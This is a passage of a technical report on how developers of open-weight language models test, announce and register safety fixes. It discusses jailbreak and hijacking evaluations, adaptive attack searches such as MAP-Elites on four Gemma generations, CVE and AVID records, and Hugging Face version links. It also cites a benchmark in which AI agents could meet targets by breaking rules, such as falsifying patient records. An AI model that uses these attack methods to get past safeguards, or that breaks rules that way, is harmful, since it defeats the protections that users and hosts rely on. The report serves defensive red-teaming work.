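The original Qwen3-235B-A22B, from April 2025, let users choose between lengthy reasoning and an immediate reply from the same set of weights. On 21 July 2025, after discussions with users, Alibaba announced that it would drop this hybrid design and train two separate models "to achieve the best possible quality". ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* quotes the announcement.

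The Instruct version replies directly, and the Thinking version reasons first. Each has 235 billion parameters, which take up about 235 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A host that had used one hybrid model for both purposes now needed room for two models or had to give one up. The Thinking version reasons for longer than before, and Qwen recommends it for highly complex problems.

Alibaba implied in its announcement that the hybrid design had held back quality, but Qwen's model cards list no particular fault, only improvements in following instructions, reasoning, using tools and matching human preferences. Matching human preferences more closely could mean better refusals, worse refusals or no change in refusals. A month later, DeepSeek made the opposite change and combined the two ways of answering in a single model, V3.1. Both companies called the result an improvement, so it is hard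 to interpret a change of design as fixing a flaw.

### Updates in 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Flash in April 2026 and the official version, V4-Flash-0731, at the end of July. Microsoft Azure's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* describes the official version as a replacement for the preview. The official version also comes with an extra module that speeds up the model by guessing several tokens ahead.

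DeepSeek changed only the post-training, but the model became far more capable. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* lists a rise in score from 7.3 to 54.4 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and from 38.7 to 76.7 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security holes in real software.

The ability behind the CyberGym result is useful to people who defend software, but attackers can use it too. Even if the new version refuses harmful requests as often as the preview did, each one it answers could do more damage. DeepSeek gives no refusal rates for either version in its notes, and it identifies no faults in the preview beyond those the low scores imply.

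On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek retired the hosted version of V4-Flash and began sending requests for it to V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai reported no results of its own on hijacking or safeguards. The model nevertheless did fairly well in CAISI's hijacking tests. CAISI selected the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each situation it tested, and none of them worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, the model resisted attack for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones.

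GLM-5.2 also refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, even when the tester added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to build an attack on a web browser's code step by step. The 30 requests openly stated a malicious purpose, so the model may be better at detecting harmful wording than detecting harm in the task itself. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

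These results would have been very useful to a company choosing an open-weight model for an email agent, but Z.ai's own notes contained nothing like them. Z.ai may not have run such tests, or may have run them and not published the results.

### Using release notes as security notices

The table lists what the developers themselves reported about six updates.

| Version | Flaw the developer named | Measured change | Security flaw named? |
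|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, March 2025 | Problems with function calls | None for the flaw; AIME score rose from 39.6 to 59.4 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | Hallucinations | 45–50% fewer when rewriting and summarising | No |
| Mistral Small 3.2, June 2025 | Endless or repetitive answers; fragile function-call template | Endless answers fell from 2.11% to 1.29% | No |
| Qwen3-235B 2507, July 2025 | None, though Alibaba dropped the hybrid design to improve quality | None for a specific flaw | No |
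| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 | Mixed Chinese and English; strange characters | None for the flaw; BrowseComp score rose from 30.0 to 38.5 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, July 2026 | None | DeepSWE score rose from 7.3 to 54.4 | No |

The developers named faults that users could see, such as an answer that never ends. They gave a rate for the fault in only two of the six cases, and Mistral's description overstated its own figure. They named no security flaw in any of the six cases, and DeepSeek named none in the rest of its change log up to November 2026. Similarly, in its Llama releases, the only faults Meta named in its earlier language models were needless refusals.

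A release note that doesn't mention security is no evidence that either the old or the new version is safe. R1-0528's notes didn't mention jailbreaks, and the model answered 94% of malicious requests in CAISI's test. GLM-5.2's developer didn't mention them either, but CAISI found the model fairly resistant.

Developers have a reason not to describe the flaws they fix. If DeepSeek described a jailbreak that worked on R1, attackers could use it against everyone who had not yet installed R1-0528. But DeepSeek could report how often a standard set of attacks succeeds against each version without publishing the attacks themselves. People still running R1 could then judge whether the update was urgent, and attackers would learn very little.

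DeepSeek's most explicit safety feature is available only on its hosted service. On 13 November 2026, DeepSeek gave developers access to the kind of safety check its own app uses. The check reviews requests and answers, and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. DeepSeek advises anyone offering a service to the public to turn it on. Anyone who downloads the weights has to find or build a substitute.

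For now, a holder who wants to know whether an update is safer has to run the same attacks on both versions or find someone who has. CAISI found that V3.1 was weaker than the earlier R1-0528, which is a good reason to make this comparison for every update.

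## Testing whether a new version removes the flaw

Suppose Meta had trained a new version of Llama 3.1 8B to stop giving out the poison recipe. Before publishing it, Meta would have to check that the new version refuses requests for the recipe, including reworded ones, and that it still handles ordinary tasks. Outsiders could run the same checks after the release.

| Test, run on both versions | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
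|---|---|---|
| Replay the reported failure | The new version refuses that request | Whether another wording works |
| Replay an archive of old failures | Known attacks work less often, and old faults have not returned | Whether new attacks work |
| Search for new attacks with equal effort | The new version is harder to break with this kind of search | Whether a better search would succeed |
| Try ordinary tasks and harmless requests | The fix did no damage to the tasks tested | Damage to other tasks |

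### Replaying the reported failure

The tester sends the reported request to both versions under the same conditions, which means matching the chat template, system prompt, precision and generation settings. Copying the conditions in the original report also helps, because an attack's success can depend on them. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) covers three attacks on seven models. In 18 of the 21 combinations, the attack success rate was higher in at least one non-standard state than in the standard one.

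One try is not enough to show that a flaw is gone, because a model's answers vary. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten answers to each jailbreak prompt and scored them for harm. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the bottom of the scale to the top. If the old model gives the poison recipe in 40% of tries, a single refusal from the new model is very weak evidence of a fix, since the old one would also refuse 60% of the time. Twenty refusals in a row would be strong evidence, because the old model would manage that in only about one in 27,000 sets of twenty tries.

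Even then, the developer may not have fixed anything on purpose. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, made 150 models with 1 billion parameters and gave them the same safety training. They used 25 sets of pretraining data, pretrained three models on each set, and post-trained each of those twice with the examples in a different order. Of the prompts that got past one model's refusals at least nine times in ten, 75.0% worked that reliably on a model that differed only in post-training order, and 60.9% did on a model that had also been pretrained separately on the same data.

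If a developer retrained the same model from scratch without fixing anything, about four in ten of its most reliable jailbreaks might become less reliable. Most would still work some of the time. The tenth of prompts that most often jailbroke one model succeeded only about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run.

### Replaying an archive of old failures

A developer that keeps a collection of all reported failures can test each candidate version against it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends building such a collection from incidents and stress tests and holding back any release that fails it. It acknowledges that this slows useful updates, and suggests stricter checks for systems that can do more harm.

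How much the developer can rely on an old archive depends on how it made the new version. Chang and colleagues measured how closely two models agreed on which prompts broke them, where a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.984 for two models that shared a pretraining run, 0.811 for models with separate pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. They also compared 91 attack templates. The template that worked best against one model also worked best against the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run and 27% of pairs that did not.

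An old archive is therefore a reasonable test for an update such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, for which DeepSeek redid only the post-training. It is a weaker test for a new generation, which usually has a new pretraining run. Real updates also change the post-training data, which these experiments mostly kept the same. Nobody has repeated the experiment with large models.

The archive is also biased towards the new version. Many of its entries were included because they broke the old model, and nobody has yet tried to break the new one.

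### Searching for new attacks

An attacker whose prompt stops working will try another. To imitate this, testers run software that sends an attack and uses the answer to adjust the next one. Defences that do well against a fixed list of attacks often do much worse against this kind of search. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several defences on a small Qwen3 model. On average, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a fixed attack had a success rate near zero against one guard, but the guard failed about a third of the time once the attacker adapted. The largest gap is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), where AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one defence and a new adaptive search succeeded 96%.

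A new version of a model can resist most known attacks while the wider weakness remains. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests both versions on an archive of 200 attacks. On the old version 60 succeed (30%), and on the new version 6 succeed (3%). The developer could truthfully announce a 90% reduction in successful attacks from its archive. It then creates 200 new attacks by searching against the new version, and 40 succeed (20%). Chance does not explain the gap between 3% and 20%, since the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 1–6% and 15–26%.

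To find out whether that wider weakness has shrunk, the developer has to run the same search against the old version. If 80 of 200 new attacks succeeded there, the update would have halved the rate. If only 42 did, the update would have fixed little beyond the archived attacks. The developer should also check whether any of the six archived attacks that still work failed on the old version. Those would be regressions, even though fewer archived attacks succeed overall.

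### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose the developer tries 300 attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.049.

If a new version shows no failures in 300 trials, the developer can rule out failure rates above about 1% with the usual 95% confidence. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass this test about once in 20 attempts. At that rate, a host that receives 10,000 attacks a month exploiting the flaw could see about 100 succeed. When no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

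The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Sending one jailbreak 300 times measures only how the model responds to that jailbreak. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put AI agents under pressure to meet a target that they could reach by breaking the rules, for example by falsifying patient records. Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rules in none of its 80 runs. But the runs used each of 40 scenarios twice, with different instructions, so the researchers counted only 40 independent trials and gave an upper limit of 8.81% for the rate of rule-breaking. With 80 independent trials, the same method would have given about 4.5%.

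The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker chooses attacks deliberately and needs only one that works.

### Regressions and needless refusals

An update can raise a model's average score and still make it fail many questions it used to answer correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares old and new answers question by question. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose by 4.8 percentage points from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, but the new version failed 85 (8.1%) of the 1,047 problems the old one had solved. Accuracy on harder mathematics rose by 1.8 points from Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3, but the new version failed 248 (55.2%) of the 449 problems the old one had solved.

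Some of the old version's correct answers were probably lucky, so the new version hasn't necessarily lost an ability when it misses a question the old one got right. But an update that looks harmless on average could still cause real trouble for a company that relies on particular answers. The developer can find which answers got worse only if it keeps the individual answers from both versions.

The developer also needs to test the new version on harmless requests close to the repaired topic. After training a model to withhold the poison recipe, the developer might ask it which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, or how hospitals treat poisoning. If the old version answered 95 of 100 such questions and the new one answers 70, the training has probably taught the model to avoid the whole subject. Add-on defences need the same check. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who built a testing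 framework called PandaGuard, found that some reduced the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%.

### Four generations of Gemma

Tests of Google's Gemma models show how much the results of replayed and fresh attacks can differ. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested one model from each of four generations, with 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters. The study appeared in June 2026, but the results below come from Mitra's November revision, which used a stricter definition of success.

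Mitra started from 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set. They fall into seven categories: chemical and biological threats, copyright, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity, misinformation and other harm. The search software combined each request with one of six strategies, such as role play, and one of six encoding options, including no encoding. It kept the attacks in a grid with 36 cells per category, one for each combination of strategy and encoding.

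In each round, the software altered and recombined earlier attacks, sent a batch of 50 to the model and had a second model score the answers. A new attack replaced the one in its grid cell if it scored higher. After 200 rounds, or about 10,000 attacks, the grid held the best attack the software had found of each kind. This method, called MAP-Elites, stops the search from returning hundreds of variations on a single trick.

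Mitra ran the search three times on each model with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices. The attack success rate here is the share of attacks in the final grid that produced a harmful answer, so it doesn't measure the chance that a typical attack succeeds.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories, average of three searches | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
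| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Original requests, without a search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Robustness fell with Gemma 3 and recovered with Gemma 4. The lowest of the three results for Gemma 3 was 32.9%, higher than any result for Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With only three searches per model, two models' results would be this fully separated by chance one time in ten. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the original requests, which involved no search, also worked best on Gemma 3.

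Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disrupted its safety training, but Gemma 4 also reads images and did best. Google may have changed its training data or methods, or the search may have found more to exploit in a more capable model. The models also grew with each generation, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a repair.

Success rates varied widely between searches. For cybercrime on Gemma 2, the three searches had success rates of 11.1%, 80.6% and 50.0%. A developer that ran only the first would have thought the model had only a minor flaw in handling cybercrime.

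Mitra then replayed the attacks from each final grid on the other three models. Only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded, depending on the pair of models, and on Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% did. If Google had tested Gemma 3 only by replaying the attacks from Gemma 2, the success rate would have dropped from 19.0% to 6.7% or less. Gemma 3 would have looked like a clear improvement, even though the rate in the fresh search was at least five times as high.

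Attacks made for later generations also mostly failed on Gemma 1, where 4.7% to 7.9% succeeded. Google could not have fixed Gemma 1 against attacks that nobody had found yet. Replayed attacks can therefore fail simply because they work best on the model they were made for, as the experiments by Chang and colleagues also suggest.

A fresh search takes more computing time than a replay, but not a prohibitive amount. Each of Mitra's searches took about four hours, compared with eight minutes for a replay. Mitra ran the Gemma model on one data-centre processor and the judge on a consumer graphics card.

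The November revision also shows that the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. In June, Mitra had counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, including harmless ones. By that count, 44% to 46% of replayed attacks succeeded on Gemma 3. The four generations ranked in the same order under both definitions. The harmful labels are also somewhat uncertain, because a small Llama model assigned them. A larger one agreed with 34 of the 46 harmful labels Mitra checked, but with only 5 of 10 for copyright.

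### Whether later versions are safer

Larger comparisons have mixed results on whether safety improves over time. Shen and colleagues tested 49 models with 19 attack methods and found no steady improvement with release date. Newer models varied more than older ones, and Qwen3 models could be worse than Qwen2.5. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 Llama and GPT models and found that attacks generally succeeded less often on newer ones. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models. Later Qwen and Mistral models were safer than their predecessors, but three models from 2025, including GLM-4.5-Air, did worse than the older Llama 3.1 8B.

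| Study | Models | Attacks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra | Four Gemma generations | A fresh search on each model | A harmful answer |
| Shen and colleagues | 49 models from many companies | 19 published methods, applied to 100 requests | The highest score, 10 out of 10, from a judge model |
| Huang and colleagues | 4 Llama and 8 GPT models | 11 published methods, applied to 60 requests | A complete answer to the harmful request |
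| Li, Zhen and colleagues | 32 open models | Five public test sets, with extra attacks added | Harmful content in the answer or the reasoning |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are between things that aren't comparable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) likewise warns that the effects of evaluation choices can be hard to distinguish from real differences between systems. The table gives several reasons to expect different results.

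One difference between the studies is the age of the attacks. When a method needed a model to prepare its attacks, Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o-mini. Their test of newer models was therefore closer to reusing old attacks than to searching for new ones. Mitra searched for attacks against each model separately. Both studies could be right, because newer models may resist known attacks better while remaining vulnerable to new ones.

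But Shen and colleagues also used published methods and found no steady improvement, so the choice of models must matter too. Huang and colleagues followed two model families, while Shen and colleagues put models of all sizes from many companies on one timeline. There, the tiny Qwen3-1.7B (attack success rate above 20%) comes after GPT-4o (below 3%). Releases of small, weakly protected models can therefore hide progress at individual companies. They don't explain the decline from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, though, because it happened within one family.

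The scoring method can change the results just as much. Huang and colleagues collected 330 answers without stock apologies, and human raters counted 73 as complete answers to harmful requests. One published scoring method flagged about 305 of the 330 as successful attacks, while another missed about three-quarters of the real successes.

Requiring a complete answer can also make a weak model look safe, because the model may fail to follow a complicated attack. Huang and colleagues noticed this with some smaller models. Newer models are usually more capable, so this effect should have raised their attack success rates. The rates in the Llama and GPT families fell anyway, which makes their improvement more convincing.

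Li, Zhen and colleagues used a stricter standard. For each model and test set, they took the highest success rate from several kinds of attack. They also counted harmful content in a model's reasoning, even if the final answer was a refusal. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B failed on 21.88% of one set of harmful requests by this standard, but on 13.30% if only the final answer counted. With reasoning off, it failed on 7.03%. An update that adds reasoning could look much worse or only somewhat worse, depending on whether users can see the reasoning.

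Li, Zhen and colleagues ranked Gemma 3 among the three safest families, although it was the weakest of the four Gemma generations Mitra tested. The two results are compatible because Li, Zhen and colleagues tested no other generation of Gemma, and a model can be safer than most of its competitors but less safe than its predecessor.

Tests of other kinds of safety also give mixed results. Li, Fung and colleagues compared current models with their predecessors in nine families, and the rate of rule-breaking fell in five and rose in four. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examines the gap between how often models write working code and how often that code is secure. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap was narrower in the newest version than in the first, but it widened in between. Comparing only the first and newest versions would not have shown this widening, nor would taking one sample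 per task instead of 50.

The apparent disagreement about Qwen may have arisen because the teams tested different versions. Shen and colleagues probably tested the original Qwen3, released in April 2025. Li, Zhen and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, released that July, was significantly safer than both the original Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. If so, the new generation was less safe at first, and a date-stamped update three months later fixed much of the problem, though Alibaba did not present it as a safety fix.

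## Announcing a fix and marking the old version as superseded

Alibaba did not present the July 2025 version of Qwen3 as a safety fix, so users happy with the April version had little reason to switch. A developer that wants people to install a fix has to explain what is wrong and how to tell whether a copy has the flaw.

### What a useful notice contains

Software companies already have a format for such notices. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known security flaw a unique identifier, so that developers, hosts and makers of security scanners know they mean the same flaw. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets rules for AI companies whose models find flaws in software. The companies must identify the product by its repository or download, list the affected versions in an easily usable form such as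 a range, and include a fix or mitigation where feasible. The programme also recommends describing which configurations are at risk and what people can do if they can't update immediately.

Most of this also works for model weights. If Meta had fixed the poison recipe flaw in Llama 3.1 8B, its notice might have looked like this invented example.

| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned version, all revisions |
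| Flaw | Explains how to make a poison when the request is worded in a certain way |
| Evidence | A fresh search for attacks succeeded 80 times in 200 on the old version and 8 times in 200 on the new one |
| Severity | High, because an unskilled user can trigger it |
| Fixed version | The new repository and the exact revision |
| Interim measure | Screen answers with Llama Guard 3 |
| Derivatives | Quantized copies have the flaw; fine-tuned models probably do too |

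The notice needs to list revisions as well as model names because one name can refer to two sets of weights, as it did with Phi-3 Mini. It could also include a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Someone who copied the weights to an offline machine a year ago could then check which version they have. The hash won't match a quantized copy, because quantizing produces new files, so people with quantized copies have to find out which checkpoint theirs came from.

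Severity is harder to state because developers have no agreed scale for it. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
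- how easily an attacker can get hold of it

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak counts as informational whatever the other three are. Otherwise the total gives a minimum level, which the assessor can raise but not lower.

Anthropic wrote the scale with hosted models in mind, and it gives odd results for open weights. A jailbreak scores zero for availability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is public. A developer that published the exact prompt in its notice would therefore raise the flaw's severity rating. Anthropic also allows a higher level when no mitigation is likely soon, which is true of every old copy whose owner never updates.

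The first score can fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. As public tools improve, an old open-weight model could likewise become less dangerous even if no one repairs it.

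### Whether CVE accepts flaws in weights

A CVE identifier would help hosts learn about a flaw in a model without reading the developer's blog. Many companies run scanners that compare their installed software with the CVE list, and these scanners could report the model's flaw alongside flaws in their web servers.

The programme's rules don't exclude AI. Notes from an October 2024 workshop held by the CVE Program (2024) describe the revised rules as technology-neutral and add, "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" Applying the rules to models has been harder. When the programme's AI working group surveyed members about which cases deserved an identifier, the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to minutes from the CVE Program (2025). By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook, and it told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in the applications around models rather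 than the models themselves.

In *No CVE, no problem*, a blog post from the security company Zafran, Keller describes an early conclusion by the group that a prompt injection generally doesn't qualify for an identifier if it only evades detection, but can if it exposes personal data or hidden functions. The poison recipe would probably not qualify, because CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness that breaks a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that explains how to make a poison has not leaked a secret, let anyone alter data or stopped working.

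OpenAI makes a similar distinction. It can issue CVE identifiers, and its policy (OpenAI, 2025) is generally to do so for important, exploitable security flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that users have to fix themselves, as they would with gpt-oss. But the policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels. OpenAI could therefore issue an identifier for a bug in the sample code it published with gpt-oss, but not for a jailbreak of the model.

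NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest argument against identifiers for models. NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks security, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both is almost always no. Any model can be jailbroken, so an identifier for each model would only repeat a known fact. NVIDIA compares the model to a database. If a website passes an attacker's unchecked text to its database, the flaw is in the website.

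This is convincing for a jailbreak that works about equally well on every version. It is less convincing once a developer has published a checkpoint that resists the attack much better, because a CVE record could then list the affected and fixed versions, which is the information users look for there. The advice to repair the application also doesn't help the laptop's owner much, since they may be running the model with only a program such as llama.cpp.

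NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for weights that an attacker has trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. People can identify and remove a specific file like this.

A software bug is usually either present or absent, but a model's flaw is measured by how often it occurs. If an update cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 20%, the register's maintainers have to decide whether to list the new version as fixed. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE and related systems were built for static flaws in code, and calls for a separate global database for AI.

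One of those related systems, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists the kinds of mistake that lead to security flaws. In April 2026 it gained a category for AI with four entries. One covers insecure settings for running a model, so a dangerous value in a repository's generation settings might fit there. But CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* acknowledges that separating common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible is still difficult.

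It is also unclear how well the CVE list captures AI flaws in practice. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) studied this by using AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI.

### A CVE record that names the wrong thing

A vulnerability record can name a model even when the flaw is somewhere else. GCVE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) lists DeepSeek "R1 through V3.1" as allowing cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, but the demonstration took place on a web domain belonging to DeepSeek's chat service. The record is tagged "disputed" because some people consider the behaviour intentional.

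The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds details to CVE records, nevertheless lists DeepSeek R1, V2 and V3 as vulnerable products. The record has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. A company that runs downloaded R1 weights on its own servers could get an urgent alert from a scanner that matches product names. The company would have nothing to fix, and installing R1-0528 might not clear the alert.

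Security teams have the same problem with ordinary software. In July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum mainly about flaws that AI finds in code. A speaker from Red Hat explained there that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers lead to false alarms. Participants supported more work on data standards but did not agree on how far to change the programme. The problem would probably be worse for models, because many quantized copies and derivatives share part of a name.

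### Registers that accept model behaviour

Some registers outside CVE do include jailbreaks. In April 2025, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. The notice listed vendors but not model versions. DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. The notice's text lists DeepSeek as affected, but its machine-readable part lists DeepSeek's products as not affected, so someone reading the text could conclude the opposite of what a scanner reports.

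The AI Vulnerability Database, AVID, is closer to what a developer would need. AVID's *Database* distinguishes a report, which documents one occurrence with evidence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure. AVID can also import CVE entries and results from automated testing software.

AVID (2026) reports that LFM2-24B-A2B, a model from Liquid AI, passed 35 of 256 prompt-injection tests in March 2026, a failure rate of 86%. The report also names the developer and the host on whose service the test ran. These details are enough for a company to decide to put a filter in front of the model. To serve as an update notice, the report would also need to identify the revision tested, name a repaired version and give that version's result on the same 256 tests.

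Keller advises companies to keep their own register of AI flaws and to treat each flaw as a real exposure even if it has no CVE number. For someone who runs open weights, this would mean recording each model's revision and regularly checking its developer's page.

### How the new_version field works

The closest thing to a standard notice on Hugging Face is the `new_version` field. The developer sets it to the new repository's name in the settings at the top of the old model's card. The old model's page then displays a banner linking to the new model, so the notice appears where the people who need it are looking.

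If the linked model has its own `new_version` field, Hugging Face follows the chain and displays the latest model in it. DeepSeek's service went through five successive replacements for R1 in 2025, ending with V3.2. If DeepSeek had set the field on each superseded model, R1's page would have linked to V3.2. If it had left the field off V3.1, R1's page would have linked to V3.1 instead.

The newest version isn't always the one a user needs. In August 2025, a chain of new-version links would have led from R1-0528 to V3.1, which CAISI later found less secure. The link field contains only a repository name, so the developer has to explain in the text of the model card whether the new version fixes a dangerous flaw or just scores better at mathematics.

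Someone also has to set the field. Hugging Face includes this step in its checklist for new releases but does not enforce it. Meta never added the field to the original Prompt Guard.

Hugging Face's staff sometimes try to add missing links from old models to their newer versions. In *Expose metadata link to next version of the model*, davanstrien added one to the metadata of ColPali, a model for searching documents. The link correctly pointed to ColPali 1.2, but the request's description named Llama 3.1 8B as the successor, probably because davanstrien had reused the text from another request.

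DeepSeek-V2.5 is a less successful case. On 10 December 2024, DeepSeek (2024) released an improved version, V2.5-1210, and announced that the V2.5 series had ended. In *Point to newer version*, victor, another member of Hugging Face's staff, then proposed adding the banner to the V2.5 card. An undated copy of the request shows it still open, though nothing prevented DeepSeek from accepting it. DeepSeek's maintainers could be slow to accept even small changes. They took 26 days to merge another one-line edit to V2.5, which xianbao (2024) had proposed that September in *Update metadata*.

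Even a correctly set banner reaches only people who look at the model's page. A server can download the old model's weights and settings without displaying that page, so a company can run a superseded version for years without seeing the banner. People who use a quantized copy from another account won't see it either.

This would be fairly easy to improve. The field is ordinary structured text, so a host could write a short program that reads it every night for each model it runs. The software that loads models could also print a warning when the field is present. For an urgent flaw, the field would also need a reason and a severity level, or people would learn to ignore the warnings.

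### What a version number would have to signal

If version numbers had a fixed meaning, users could learn something about an update before reading its release notes. Ordinary software often uses semantic versioning, with numbers such as 2.4.1. The first number changes when an update may break other programs, the second when it adds features, and the third when it only fixes bugs.

Hugging Face has no such system for models. To see what people do instead, Ajibode and colleagues sampled 384 names from their collection of language models, at most one per owner, and sorted the parts of each name into 12 types. About 71% of the names included an identifier the owner chose, 40% included the base model and 34% the size. The parts formed 148 different naming patterns. Some names were hard to interpret, such as one that ended in "11-15".

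The researchers found that names and documentation left 40.87% of weight changes unmarked, but the share of unmarked changes that users would notice is probably smaller. They identified version numbers by looking for a "v" followed by digits, which would miss the 3.1 in Llama 3.1 and the date in DeepSeek-R1-0528. They also counted a weight file as changed whenever its hash changed, which can happen without any real difference in behaviour, as it probably did when Hugging Face's staff replaced the files for the largest Llama 3.1. Some unmarked changes are large, though, as with Phi-3 Mini.

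A useful version number for a model would show whether the weights have changed, because that determines how much testing a user needs to do. The third number could mark fixes that leave the weights alone, so Llama 3.1.1 might be Llama 3.1 with a corrected template. The second could mark retrained weights that work with the same software, and the first a new architecture or output format. Under this scheme, Prompt Guard's replacement deserved its new first number because its labels changed, and a program written for the old labels could stop blocking attacks.

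Developers can't use a model's version number to promise that everything except the flaw stays the same, as they can with a bug-fix number in ordinary software, because retraining can change any answer. For example, Llama 3.1 8B got some school mathematics questions wrong that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. Developers can use the version number to show users how carefully to test the new model, but they still have to explain in the notice why the testing is worth the effort.

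### How much to reveal, and when

The developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw and wait to publish the details until no vulnerable copy is left, but with an open-weight model, some vulnerable copies always remain. OpenAI asks people who report security flaws to keep the details private until a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place. For downloaded weights, "in place" could mean that the developer has published a fixed version or that most people have installed it, which may never happen.

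Withholding the details of a flaw also causes problems. If Meta wrote only that a new Llama "improves safety", the company with the customer letters could not tell whether the flaw affected its assistant, and would probably put off an expensive upgrade. If Meta published the exact prompt that triggers the flaw, the company could test its assistant in a minute, but an attacker could use the same prompt on every copy that nobody had updated.

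How much the details of a flaw help attackers and users depends on the flaw. Suppose an attacker can hijack an email agent by planting instructions in a message. The victim is the person who runs the agent, and installing the new version of the model protects them, so it makes sense to give them strong evidence that they need it.

The poison recipe is different because someone who wants it can download the old model and ask, however many other people have upgraded. Publishing the prompt would help that person directly, while defenders would gain mainly the ability to test their own products. Most of the help would go to unskilled attackers, who could copy and paste the prompt, since skilled ones could train the safeguards out anyway.

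In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) describe how their organisation, FAR.AI, discloses flaws. It tells developers about flaws they can patch, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community so that companies and policymakers can make informed decisions. Under this policy, the permanence of open weights is a reason to publish, because some copies will never be repaired. The case for publishing is strongest when attackers already know the method but defenders don't.

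A developer could instead publish the fixed weights at once and hold back the details for a set period, perhaps 90 days. In that time, large hosts could switch their customers and volunteers could make new quantized copies. Without a deadline, a company could use "coordination" as an excuse to say nothing. The deadline would not suit every fix, though, since Prompt Guard's replacement took nine months.

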